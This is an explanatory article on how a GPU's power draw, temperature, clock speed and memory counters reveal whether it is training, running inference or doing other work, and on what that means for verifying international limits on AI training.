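# Physical side channels of computation: what a GPU's power, heat, clock and memory traffic reveal about its workload

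## What a chip gives away while it works, and who wants to know

A graphics processor, or GPU, carries out thousands of simple arithmetic operations at the same time. Most large AI models run on GPUs because neural networks consist mainly of multiplications and additions that can be done in parallel. Each operation uses a little electrical energy, nearly all of which leaves the chip as heat. A GPU's current, temperature, clock speed and memory traffic therefore change with the work it is doing, and someone who records them learns something about that work even without access to the software, data or results. How much they learn matters to engineers and now also to policymakers, because several proposals for AI rules depend on outsiders being able to check what large collections of chips are doing.

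A chip's workload is the work it is running. Four kinds matter for this sort of checking: training an AI model, inference (using a trained model), computation unrelated to AI, and idling.

### Training and inference, phase by phase

A neural network is a chain of layers, each holding a large table of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights by repeating the same three-phase step many times.

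In the forward pass, a batch of text, split into word fragments called tokens, goes through the layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights and passes the result on. The model's predictions come out at the end, and the software reduces their errors to a single number, the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally, the optimizer update shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

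The backward pass costs about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, and the reason is visible in a single layer. Let X be the layer's input, a table with *b* rows (one per token) and *m* columns, and let W be its weights, with *m* rows and *n* columns. The forward pass computes Y = XW. That table has *b* × *n* entries, each of which takes about *m* multiplications and *m* additions, so the cost is 2*bmn* operations. The backward pass arrives at the layer with G, the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, and it needs two products:

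- XᵀG, the gradient for the weights, which the optimizer will use;
- GWᵀ, the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer before it needs in order to continue.

Both products combine the same three dimensions, so each takes 2*bmn* operations, or 4*bmn* together. Across all layers, a model with N weights needs roughly 2N operations per token in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass, or 6N in all. This estimate leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another. It also leaves out the extra work in many large runs, which discard intermediate results to save memory and then repeat much of the forward pass to recover them.

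The optimizer update needs perhaps ten operations per weight, once per step, however many tokens the batch held. For a model with a billion weights and a batch of a million tokens, the forward pass takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, the backward pass 4 × 10¹⁵, and the update roughly 10¹⁰. The update still takes noticeable time because the chip has to fetch every weight from memory, along with its gradient and usually a couple of running averages, and then write the new values back. The arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting for data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current drawn by a single GPU and found that training stands out most because of this brief, quiet phase.

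Inference consists only of forward passes, with no loss, gradients or weight updates. In a language model, these passes come in two phases. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, so each weight fetched from memory is used for many tokens. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must fetch all the weights again for every token, and it does only about two operations per weight. With the same billion-weight model, a 2,000-token prompt requires a burst of 4 × 10¹² operations, and each token of the answer then requires 2 × 10⁹. Companies that serve many users decode for dozens of them at once, so each fetched weight is used for more tokens, but memory speed usually remains the limit.

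Prefill and the forward pass of training use nearly the same arithmetic, so a very short observation of a chip during either may well be ambiguous. The next steps are easier to tell apart, because training continues with a backward pass and a weight update, while inference generates tokens one at a time.

### From eavesdropping to monitoring

Someone who hears a neighbour's washing machine through the wall can tell whether it is filling, tumbling or spinning. After a few weeks they could say how many loads the household washes, and perhaps whether today's programme is unusual, but not what clothes are in the drum. The noise is a side channel, which is a physical or timing effect of a process that carries information about it without being one of its outputs. A computation's outputs are the numbers it returns, and its side channels include the power it uses, the heat it produces and the time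 it takes.

The study of physical side channels grew out of attempts to get at secrets, and Gargiulo and Kulp note that most of the published work describes attacks. Attacks on AI have targeted a network's design, its weights and even the text its users typed. Defenders later began using the same side channels. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security, which Gargiulo and Kulp date to 2015. In 2019 a group of computer architects presented EMMA, which checks the software on small embedded devices through their electromagnetic emissions. MagTracer followed in 2023 and uses magnetic leakage from a GPU to detect cryptojacking, in which an intruder secretly uses someone else's machine to mine cryptocurrency.

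The defender in these cases needs to know much less than the thief. To catch cryptojacking, it is enough to know that the GPU is mining. A measurement is content-agnostic if it is meant to show only the kind or amount of work, not the weights, data or settings. For example, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings from GPUs once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Collecting them requires no access to code, weights or training data. But the definition covers only what a measurement is meant to show, so a recording good enough to separate training from inference might also contain details that its owner never intended to share. Past attacks give operators reason to worry about this.

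### Rules that need an outside check

The best-known rule on large training runs so far is the American Executive Order 14110, which was in force from October 2023 to January 2025 and required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this threshold as its example of a limit on computation. At six operations per weight per token, a model with a trillion weights would cross it after about 17 trillion tokens. An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2020, peaks at 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number formats common in training. Ten thousand A100s would need slightly more than a year to reach the threshold at that peak, which real runs do not sustain. Newer chips are several times faster, but reaching the threshold still takes an industrial-scale operation.

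A reporting duty of this kind relies on the developer to count honestly. That may be enough for a domestic rule that courts can enforce, but it is a weak basis for an agreement between rival states, because a state that secretly breaks the agreement can gain from the others' restraint. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that well-resourced states are actively trying to evade the rules, and conclude that governments need ways to check compliance that do not depend on goodwill.

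The obvious check is to let an inspector read the code and look at the model, but the operator (the party that runs the chips and controls their software) has good reasons to refuse. Trained weights are expensive and easy to copy, and Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures a state might guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The verifier, the outside party doing the checking, then cannot see most of what would confirm the operator's account, and it cannot accept that account on trust.

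Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, made one of the first detailed attempts to solve this problem. In his scheme, the firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory, and the developer later has to show that a permitted run produced them, without exposing its models, data or hyperparameters (the settings of a training run). Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether a given job was training at all. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent layers of checking, from security features inside the chip to whistleblowers. One layer is analogue sensors beside the chips, meant to reveal large undeclared uses of computing power. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that runs slower than it should, chips that use more power than the declared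 work needs, and a detailed physical signature that differs from the expected one.

Sensors outside the chip, such as a meter on the power feed, an antenna or a thermal camera, are attractive to verifiers because they bypass the operator-controlled hardware and software that relay the GPU's own power and temperature readings. Verifiers could also add them to existing data centres.

Scher and Thiergart expect sorting workloads by power draw and similar measures to be difficult against a determined state, but are more hopeful about a version in which inspectors get temporary access to the code while they record what permitted work looks like. Baker and colleagues warn that inferring a chip's activity from outside is imprecise, so the method suits situations where a modest amount of undeclared computing would do little harm. Keeping the margin of error small might require one sensor per chip,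 or millions of sensors. Both reports relied largely on reasoning from first principles. Experiments that quantify these difficulties for AI chips with an uncooperative operator are very recent, mostly from 2026.

### Three questions for a physical signal

A verifier might first ask what kind of work a chip is doing. That answer would give the verifier most of what it needs to check a ban on training in a data centre licensed only to serve users.

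A second question is whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared. An operator might declare that a cluster is training a small medical model when it is in fact training a much larger general one. Identifying the work as "training" would then be correct even though the declaration is false. The two questions also need different evidence. Recognising training in general requires examples of many kinds of training and of everything else. In the framing of *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a verifier checking a declaration needs recordings of the permitted work and flags whatever departs from them.

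The American threshold concerned a total amount of computation, and labelling each stretch of time by type of work does not supply that total. Kimpson and colleagues therefore separate "how much" from "what type". They regard power as the natural signal for "how much" because every operation uses energy, so the total energy puts some limit on the total work. How tight that limit is depends on how constant the energy per operation is, and that energy varies a good deal.

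### How to score a detector

Studies of the first two questions usually cut a recording into short windows and use a detector to classify each one. In the invented example below, a detector sorts 1,000 windows from a GPU whose true workload is known. Idling counts as non-AI work.

| True workload | Labelled training | Labelled inference | Labelled non-AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
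| Inference | 12 | 582 | 6 | 600 |
| Non-AI | 6 | 6 | 288 | 300 |

If the verifier is looking for training, the detection rate is the share of training windows that the detector flags as training, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of all other windows that it flags as training, here 12 plus 6 out of 900, or 2%. Adjusting the detector's threshold to catch more training also produces more false alarms, so a detection rate is not very informative without its false-alarm rate.

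Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Here it is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, which overstates how good the detector is, because it misses a fifth of the training. A useless detector that labeled every training window "inference" and got everything else right would still reach 90%.

The macro-averaged F1 score corrects for this by giving each class equal weight, however many windows it has. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the fraction of windows labeled as that class that belong to it, and recall, the class's detection rate. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the result is low if either precision or recall is low. For training, precision is 80/98 and recall is 80/100, so F1 is about 0.81. F1 is 0.96 for inference and 0.97 for non-AI work, and the average of the three is 0.91. The useless detector, with an F1 of zero for training,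 scores only 0.64.

At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a GPU doing nothing forbidden would set off about 14 false flags an hour, because an hour holds 720 five-second windows. A thousand such GPUs would set off about 14,000. If only one window in a thousand were training, the detector would raise some 25 false flags for every correct one. Kimpson therefore also counts false alarms per monitored hour, and requires several flagged windows close together before an alarm begins. The false alarms that remain take up inspectors' time and can also burden developers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and enforce rules on them, points out that a developer whose permitted work triggers such a check may not want to clear itself by revealing what the work was.

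## How arithmetic and data movement become power and heat

No detector can distinguish two workloads that leave the same trace, so the physics of the chip limits how low the error rates can go. A GPU contains tens of billions of transistors, which are switches that connect short stretches of wire either to the supply voltage, which represents a 1, or to ground, which represents a 0.

### From switches to watts

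A wire and the transistor inputs attached to it hold a small electric charge at the supply voltage V, in proportion to their capacitance c. Raising the wire from 0 to V takes cV² of energy. Half of that immediately turns to heat in the transistor driving the wire. The other half stays in the wire until it drops back to 0, and then turns to heat as well. A wire that keeps its value uses almost no energy, so most of the chip's energy goes to changing bits.

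Summing over the whole chip gives the textbook formula from which Kimpson and colleagues start:

P = αCV²f + P_static

P is the chip's power in watts, C is the total capacitance of its logic, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency, in ticks per second. The activity factor α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of C that switches in a given tick. P_static is the power the chip draws whether or not anything switches. Much of it comes from leakage, the current that flows through transistors that are nominally off.

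A verifier cares about operations, though, and the formula counts ticks. If the chip completes k operations per tick, its rate of operations is F = kf. Replacing f with F/k turns the first term into (αCV²/k) × F. The part in brackets is the energy per operation, r, in joules. All of these quantities can change from moment to moment, so the general form is:

P(t) = r(t)F(t) + P₀(t), with r = αCV²/k

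P₀ is the overhead: the static power plus anything else that does not depend on the rate of operations, such as cooling.

The clock frequency cancels out of r. At its top clock of 1,410 MHz, for example, an A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 221,000 per tick. If each operation uses one picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule), each tick uses 0.22 microjoules. At half the clock speed, each tick still completes 221,000 operations and uses the same energy, but there are half as many ticks per second. Power and output both halve, so the energy per operation stays the same. This assumes that the voltage is constant, but on a real GPU it usually changes with the clock speed.

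A power meter measures only P, and many combinations of r, F and P₀ produce the same reading. How much this ambiguity matters depends on how much r and P₀ can vary.

### What one operation costs

Kimpson and colleagues measured this on an A100. The card multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices back to back for about a second and a half at a time. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, about 17 billion, so they knew the exact count and only had to measure the energy. They repeated this for 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of operand values (the numbers being multiplied) and two locations for the data. For each factor, they compared the settings that used the most and least energy, with the other two factors fixed.

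| Factor | Range | Change in energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | 13.5-fold |
| Operand values | all zeros to constantly alternating bits | 1.88-fold |
| Data locality | data in on-chip cache or streamed from main memory | 1.04-fold |
| Supply voltage | not varied; roughly ±10% assumed | about 1.5-fold (assumed) |

The combination that used the least energy, 8-bit zeros, took 0.786 pJ per operation. The one that used the most, 32-bit numbers with alternating bits, took 19.5 pJ, almost 25 times as much. Multiplying the three measured factors predicts 26.5 times as much, so the factors act nearly independently.

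Number format matters most because a multiplier for longer numbers needs many more transistors, all of which have to switch. Part of the 13.5 probably comes from a difference in circuits, because the A100 does plain 32-bit arithmetic on its general-purpose cores, at up to 19.5 trillion operations per second, and handles the shorter formats on specialised matrix units.

Operand values affect power through α. A multiplier's input wires never change if it receives only zeros, and they all flip on every clock cycle if its inputs alternate between a bit pattern and its complement. Random numbers flip about half the wires each cycle, yet in these measurements they used nearly as much power as the alternating pattern.

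Data locality has only a small effect on the energy used by a large matrix multiplication. Fetching a number from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip, but each number is then used in thousands of operations, so the fetch adds little energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues expect the effect of locality to be substantially larger for work that reuses its data less.

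They could not vary the voltage because the chip sets it to match the clock, which the computing centre did not let users change. The figure of 1.5 is based on the assumption that voltages vary by about 10% either side of one volt, which gives (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

The spread comes from the work and very little from differences between cards. Three more A100s of the same model gave results within 2 or 3% of the first. Bare multiplications may also use unusually little energy. When Kimpson and colleagues ran a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text with mostly 8-bit arithmetic, each additional operation used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, depending on the shape of the input, compared with 0.53 pJ for an additional 8-bit multiplication of zeros.

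Those last three figures are marginal energies, the extra energy used by each additional operation, which is r in the equation. The 60-combination sweep instead divided the total energy by the number of operations, so its figures also include a share of the overhead. For 16-bit zeros, the marginal energy is 0.77 pJ, and the figure from total energy is 0.39 pJ higher.

### Reading 200 watts

Suppose a meter on an A100 reads 200 W, and the verifier somehow knows that the card is doing large 16-bit matrix multiplications. In the sweep, 16-bit work took between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, as total energy over total operations. Dividing 200 W by each figure gives the possible rates:

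- 200 / (1.10 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 182 trillion operations per second;
- 200 / (2.19 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 91 trillion operations per second.

The total-energy figures already include idle power, so the verifier does not need to subtract it first. But they come from a card that was constantly busy. If a card keeps pausing, its overhead is spread over fewer operations, and both rates are too high. If the verifier also does not know the number format, the range is about 10 to 254 trillion operations per second.

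The overhead is uncertain too, since an idle card's power depends partly on what the card was doing shortly before. In 25 readings of the idle A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 62.9 and 96.2 W. The lowest reading came from a cold card that no program had opened yet, and the highest came straight after heavy work. Over the next few readings, the draw fell from that peak to 76.5 W. Leakage probably explains part of the decline, since it grows with temperature. *Heat* (2025) gives it as proportional to T²e^(−a/T), where T is the absolute temperature and a is a constant.

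If the marginal energy per operation is exactly 0.77 pJ and only the overhead varies between the two idle extremes, 104 to 137 W of the 200 W remains for arithmetic, enough for 135 to 178 trillion operations per second. This uncertainty in r and P₀ limits how much undeclared computation a power meter can rule out.

### When memory sets the pace

All of these estimates are for large matrix multiplications, in which the arithmetic units are busy nearly all the time. In much other AI work they are waiting for data. The roofline model is a standard way to work out whether arithmetic or memory holds a computation back. It needs one property of the work, its arithmetic intensity I, which is the number of operations performed for each byte moved between the chip and its main memory. If the arithmetic units can do at most F_max operations per second and the memory can deliver B bytes per second,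 then:

F ≤ min(F_max, I × B)

This limit rises in a straight line with intensity up to a corner called the ridge, at I = F_max/B, and is flat beyond it. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ridge for NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre GPU rated at 700 W, as about 206 operations per byte, which is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 4.8 trillion bytes per second. Work below the ridge is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not speed it up, and work above it is compute-bound.

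The intensity of a neural-network layer depends on the sizes of its matrices. For the 2*bmn* operations of a forward pass (*b* tokens, *m* by *n* weights), the chip has to move at least *bm* + *mn* + *bn* numbers, at two bytes each in a 16-bit format. When *b* is small, the weights make up nearly all of that traffic, and the intensity is about *b* operations per byte because all *b* tokens share each fetch of the weights. The table below applies this to a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights on an H200. The figure for the optimizer update is based on an assumed 28 bytes of traffic for the ten operations per weight (four numbers read and three written back, at four bytes each).

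| Phase | Operations per byte | Highest possible rate (trillion per second) | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, or a forward or backward pass in training, 4,096 tokens | 1,365 | 989 | 100% |
| Decode, 32 users at once | 32 | 151 | 15% |
| Decode, one user | 1 | 4.8 | 0.5% |
| Optimizer update | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.2% |

These ceilings apply to an idealised layer and leave out the operations that compare tokens with one another. Measurements agree with the general picture. Ma and colleagues profiled five language models of about four billion weights each on an H200 and found that the matrix multiplications were at the compute ceiling during prefill and on the memory-bound slope during decode.

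Power often follows the same pattern. *RPU* (2026) reports that an H100 drew 90% of its rated power during prefill. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes a typical request as a short burst at high power followed by a long stretch at lower power. Ma and colleagues measured only 147 to 292 W during decode on the 700 W H200, either for a single user or for up to 32 users with answers of about a thousand tokens.

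But memory-bound work isn't always low-power, because moving data also means charging wires, often long ones. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found no power saving from memory-bound work on a laptop GPU and a small embedded board running models that take images and text. Average power per request stayed constant whatever the input, even though decode was memory-bound and took up most of the running time. The paper's explanation is that memory traffic itself uses a substantial fraction of the power budget.

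The low readings on the H200 are also partly due to software. Ma and colleagues ran their models in a mode where the host computer launches each small GPU program separately, and when answers were short, the GPU was running these programs less than half of the time. They expect power to rise with software that closes the gaps between programs. Even in their setup, a large batch with long answers brought some models close to the full 700 W, because the chip then had to fetch a growing store of data about earlier tokens to generate each new one. How far power falls between prefill and decode therefore depends on the chip, the software and the number of users, so a power reading alone does not reliably identify either phase.

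Energy per operation changes more reliably. *RPU* reports about 1.0 pJ per 16-bit operation for compute-bound work on an H100, and 10 to 1,000 times more for inference with few users. A rough check using Ma and colleagues' data gives a similar result. One of their models drew about 210 W while decoding for a single user. At that arithmetic intensity, the H200 can do at most 4.8 trillion useful operations per second, so each one used at least 44 pJ. The earlier range of 91 to 182 trillion operations per second therefore applies only to compute-bound work. During decode, 200 W might correspond to a few trillion operations per second.

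The optimizer update is furthest to the left on the roofline, meaning it does the least arithmetic per byte moved. For a model with a billion weights, it moves 28 gigabytes, which takes an H200 about six milliseconds at full memory speed. The chip could do almost six trillion operations in that time, but the update needs only ten billion. This low rate of arithmetic fits the quiet phase in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings.

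### Temperature as a slow copy of power

Power responds to a change in the work almost immediately. In *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), an external meter showed a GPU's true draw rising nearly instantly when a test load began. Temperature takes much longer, because the heat has to warm the chip and its heat sink first. The simplest description treats the GPU as one lump of material at a single temperature T, with cooling air at temperature T_air flowing past:

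H × dT/dt = P − (T − T_air)/R

H is the heat capacity, the number of joules needed to warm the lump by one degree. R is the thermal resistance, which is how many degrees above the air temperature the lump eventually settles for each watt of power. The left side is the heat that stays in the lump, and the right side is the heat coming in minus the heat the air carries away.

If the power jumps to a new level and stays there, the temperature approaches its new steady value exponentially. After a time t, it has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of the change, where τ = RH is the time constant. The temperature covers 63% of the change after one time constant and 95% after three.

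Abera and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters*, fitted an equation of this form to readings from two older NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the V100 and the A100, during language-model inference. Their coefficients imply a time constant of about 25 seconds and a final rise of 0.04 °C per watt. The typical error was 1.5 °C on data left out of the fit. With these values, a 200 W jump in power warms the GPU by 0.3 °C after one second, 5 °C after 25 seconds, a little over 7 °C after a minute, and eventually 8 °C.

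Fast changes in power therefore barely affect the temperature. If power swings smoothly up and down with period p, the temperature swing shrinks to 1/√(1 + (2πτ/p)²) of what it would be if each power level lasted long enough for the temperature to settle. If a training run repeats its step every second and power swings by 200 W each time, a GPU with a time constant τ of 25 seconds changes temperature by about 0.05 °C, and NVIDIA GPUs report temperature in whole degrees. The same swing repeated every five minutes changes it by about 7 °C. Temperature readings can show when a job started and ended, but not the phases within a training step.

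In principle, one can solve the equation for power using measured temperatures, but calculating dT/dt requires subtracting two nearly equal readings. With Abera and Chen's coefficients, an error of one degree in the temperature change over one second produces an error of about 630 W in the calculated power. Averaging over minutes makes the result usable but removes the fast detail that a verifier would want.

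A chip's time constant can also change with its load. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) reports time constants of 20 seconds under one load and 45 seconds under another on an Apple M5 laptop, most likely because the fans sped up only when the load was heavy. A single-lump model still matched each temperature curve to within a degree. *HeatCache* (2026) models liquid-cooled GPUs as a chain of four lumps (the chip, its package, the coolant and the radiator), each with its own heat capacity. In such a model, the chip's temperature can change quickly while the coolant and radiator are still warming up.

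### How the governor ties the signals together

Control software and firmware on the GPU, usually called the governor, adjust its voltage and clock speed many times a second. Engineers call this dynamic voltage and frequency scaling. Transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so every clock speed needs a certain minimum voltage, and each GPU model has a curve that pairs the two. When software requests a lower clock speed, the voltage drops automatically. *ETCInfer* (Lu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) assumes this behaviour in its scheduler for AI data centres.

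The energy per operation, r, still depends on the clock frequency f. Although f cancels out of r, V² remains, and V depends on f. If the voltage rose in exact proportion to the clock, switching power would grow with the cube of the clock speed and r with its square. Real voltage curves are flatter than that over much of their range.

Abera and Chen's data indicate the size of the effect. They ran the same 3,047-token request on a pair of V100s at several clock speeds. The pair drew 88 W for 4.2 seconds at 1,000 MHz and 220 W for 3.7 seconds at 1,500 MHz. Energy for the same work therefore rose from about 366 to 817 joules, a factor of 2.2. This is well above the factor of 1.5 that Kimpson and colleagues assumed, though the clock range here is much wider. Power almost doubled between 1,000 and 1,200 MHz, more than even the cube law allows, so something besides the voltage must have changed.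 Ma and colleagues saw a much weaker effect during decode on the H200, where cutting the clock to a fifth reduced power by a factor of only about 1.5. The memory kept its own clock throughout, and static power does not fall with frequency. Nobody has yet measured the voltage factor for A100 arithmetic the way Kimpson and colleagues measured the other three factors.

The governor also enforces limits on power and temperature. A GPU can run at a high clock while it stays below both. When it reaches either limit, the governor lowers the clock and voltage until the chip is back within bounds. Kimpson and colleagues saw this in a second sweep that varied only the operand values of 16-bit work. The clock fell from 1,410 MHz for the operands that used the least energy to 1,335 MHz for those that used the most. The slightly lower voltage at 1,335 MHz reduced the energy those operands used, so the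 measured spread was 1.83, compared with 1.88 in the main sweep.

The signal that carries the information can therefore depend on which limit is active. *Hot Pixels* (2023), a study of attacks through these signals, varied the number of 1-bits in the data that two consumer graphics cards processed. An AMD Radeon RX 6600 was already close to its limit of about 100 W. Its power stayed between 97.5 and 98.1 W, while its clock fell steadily as the number of 1-bits rose. An NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 stayed at 1.91 GHz regardless of the data, but its power and temperature varied with the number of 1-bits.

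The phases of inference differ in the same way. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, an H200 limited to 600 W ran the large multiplications of prefill at 1.5 to 1.6 GHz and those of decode at about 1.83 GHz, so clock speed may itself be evidence of the workload. Changing the power limit had no effect on most decode work. With thousand-token answers for a single user, power stayed between 150 and 215 W whether the limit was 280 or 700 W.

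A GPU's clock and power can drop even when it has not overheated. *A Physics-Aware Framework for Short-Term GPU Power Forecasting of AI Data Centers* (AlShaikh Saleh, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) examined sudden power drops of more than 15% in records from an MIT computing cluster. The drops coincided with long periods of high utilisation, and the GPUs never reached the 80 to 90 °C at which thermal protection would have activated. A GPU at its power limit is hard to interpret from outside because its power reading stays nearly flat. If the energy per operation rises, the rate of operations falls to compensate.

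## Sorting workloads by the GPU's own counters

Power alone does not reliably identify a workload, so a verifier does better by recording several signals for long enough to show a pattern. Computing centres identified programs this way years before anyone proposed using the method to check compliance with AI rules. Their task was easier because they were monitoring their own machines and assumed that users were not hiding anything.

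### Early attempts on supercomputers

A research computing centre knows which programs its users applied to run, but often doesn't know which ones they actually run. In 2014, for instance, researchers used a US National Science Foundation supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to recognise programs from the electricity used by a whole rack. They worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory between 2015 and 2017, on a rack of 36 computers with ordinary processors rather than GPUs. A single sensor in the rack's power feed recorded the current 120 times a second.

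They chose twelve benchmark programs that imitate common kinds of scientific computing, ran each one 50 times, and dropped two that finished too quickly. They cut the recordings into two-second windows and described each window by 24 numbers, including its highest value, its spread and the strength of its fluctuations at different time scales. They then classified four consecutive windows at a time.

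The classifier was a random forest, a method that later GPU studies also use. A random forest combines many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers, such as whether the highest current exceeds 30 amperes, until it reaches a label. Each is built from a different random part of the examples and the numbers, and the forest outputs the label that most trees reach.

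With one program running at a time, the forest identified the three heaviest programs perfectly and three others with F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.95. But it recognised only 3% of the samples of CG, whose current looked much like that of another program, EP. It also mislabelled so many other programs as IS, a sorting benchmark, that only 17% of its IS labels were right. Copos and Peisert found that heavy programs with a distinctive rhythm are easy to recognise and that programs with a nearly constant current are hard.

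They also added recordings together to imitate a rack running several jobs. Average accuracy fell with each added job, but one heavy program remained recognisable about 93% of the time among ten others.

Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, tried a similar approach on a single IBM server. They wanted to help a scheduler match jobs to the supply of renewable electricity, which requires knowing how much power each job will use. They found the server's own power readings too coarse, so they put meters that took 200 samples a second between the wall sockets and its four power supplies. Their classifier gave each new stretch of recording the label of the most similar example.

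The classifier distinguished six programs with a macro-averaged F1 of 98% when each program always ran with the same settings. A second experiment used another version of the programs and varied the number of parallel processes, and the score fell to 85%. Results improved again when each number of processes had its own label. A trace therefore depends on how a program is run as well as on which program it is. This makes verification harder, because a verifier needs one label, "training", to cover a very wide range of settings.

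Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used readings from the GPUs themselves instead of an external meter. They released data from 3,430 labelled jobs on a cluster of NVIDIA V100s at MIT. Each GPU recorded seven values about nine times a second: processor utilisation, memory utilisation, free memory, used memory, two temperatures, and power. The challenge was to use one minute of these readings to identify which of 26 neural-network designs a GPU was running.

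The most accurate baseline was a random forest that used only 28 numbers to summarize each minute of readings. Seven measured how much each reading varied, and the other 21 measured how strongly each pair of readings rose and fell together. The forest was right 93.0% of the time on a minute from the middle of the job, compared with about 4% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 81.8% on the first minute, probably because most jobs start by loading and preparing data similarly.

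The 93% may be somewhat too high. Many jobs used several GPUs, and Tang and colleagues do not say whether they kept all of a job's recordings together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they did not, some test recordings closely resembled training recordings from the same job.

Every labelled job in the study was a neural network in training, so the data can't show whether a GPU's own readings distinguish training from inference or from non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless cite the study as earlier evidence that AI work can be told apart from other computing. The data do show that the readings differ even between similar networks, so they may reveal more detail than an operator wants to share.

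### Nine readings a second

NVIDIA's driver includes the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which reports the state of each GPU. The command-line tool nvidia-smi prints the same values. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these values.

| Reading | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | % | share of recent time in which any program was running on the GPU |
| Memory utilisation | % | share of recent time in which the GPU was reading or writing its main memory |
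| Memory used | MB | main memory that programs have reserved |
| Power draw | W | power of the whole card |
| Temperature | °C | temperature of the chip |
| Core clock | MHz | speed of the arithmetic units |
| Memory clock | MHz | speed of the main memory |
| PCIe sent | MB/s | data leaving the GPU for the host computer |
| PCIe received | MB/s | data arriving from the host computer |

GPU utilisation is the easiest of these counters to misread. It measures the share of time that the GPU is running any program, so a small program that keeps one of the chip's hundred or so cores busy can produce a reading of 100%. Decode for a single user and the forward pass of a training run may well give the same figure, although the forward pass does far more arithmetic. The power and clock readings are more useful for separating such cases.

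The readings are available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016, and Rahman and Tajdari report that polling them once a second does not measurably slow the GPU's work. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would produce almost eight billion numbers a day, which is a modest amount of data for a facility that size.

The power reading has the best-documented errors. On most cards, the current flows through a resistor of a few thousandths of an ohm, and a small chip measures the voltage across it. Ten amperes through five thousandths of an ohm produce 0.05 volts, and with a 12-volt supply that current amounts to 120 watts. Some older and cheaper cards have no such circuit and estimate power from the activity of different parts of the GPU.

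*Part-time Power Measurements*, a study of more than 70 GPUs, compared these readings with those of an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation gives the error as ±5 W, but the study found that it was closer to ±5%, or about 35 W on a card drawing 700 W. It also found that the A100 and H100 measure their power only a quarter of the time, so the readings miss whatever happens in the other three quarters. When the researchers repeated a program that ran for about a third of a second on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 W.

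A 5% error matters little for sorting workloads, because the difference in power between an idle card and a busy one is much larger. The gaps between the sensor's measurements matter more when power changes quickly. If a training step takes a second or less, its low-power phase may fall in the quarter of the time that the sensor measures, which makes the reading too low, or in the three quarters that it misses, which makes the reading too high. Averaging over many steps helps only if the timing of the steps shifts relative to the sensor's measurements.

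Polling faster would recover little of the missing detail. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external power meter, reports that NVIDIA GPUs update their power readings only about ten times a second. Many readings are also averages, and NVIDIA describes the standard power reading on recent cards as an average over one second.

At one reading a second, a fast rhythm can also look like a slow one. If a training step takes 0.9 seconds, each reading comes a ninth of a step later in the cycle than the one before, so the pattern appears to repeat every nine seconds. If each reading is a one-second average, about a tenth of the swing is left. Some trace of the rhythm may survive, but the phases within a step can't be recovered from the readings.

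Rahman and Tajdari checked the power readings of one desktop card, an RTX 5080, against a smart plug that metered the whole computer. In 13 recordings of undisguised work or idling, the computer's power rose by 0.97 W for each additional watt that the card reported, which is close to what an accurate sensor would give. Readings for individual seconds still typically differed from this relationship by 38 W. The plug also measured the power used by the computer's main processor, which the GPU's readings do not include.

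### How the classifier works

Rahman and Tajdari set out to determine whether a GPU is training a model. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models from four hardware generations, ranging from a laptop card with 6 GB of memory to the B200, a data-centre GPU with 192 GB. Some runs used up to eight GPUs in one machine. The recordings total about 117 GPU-hours.
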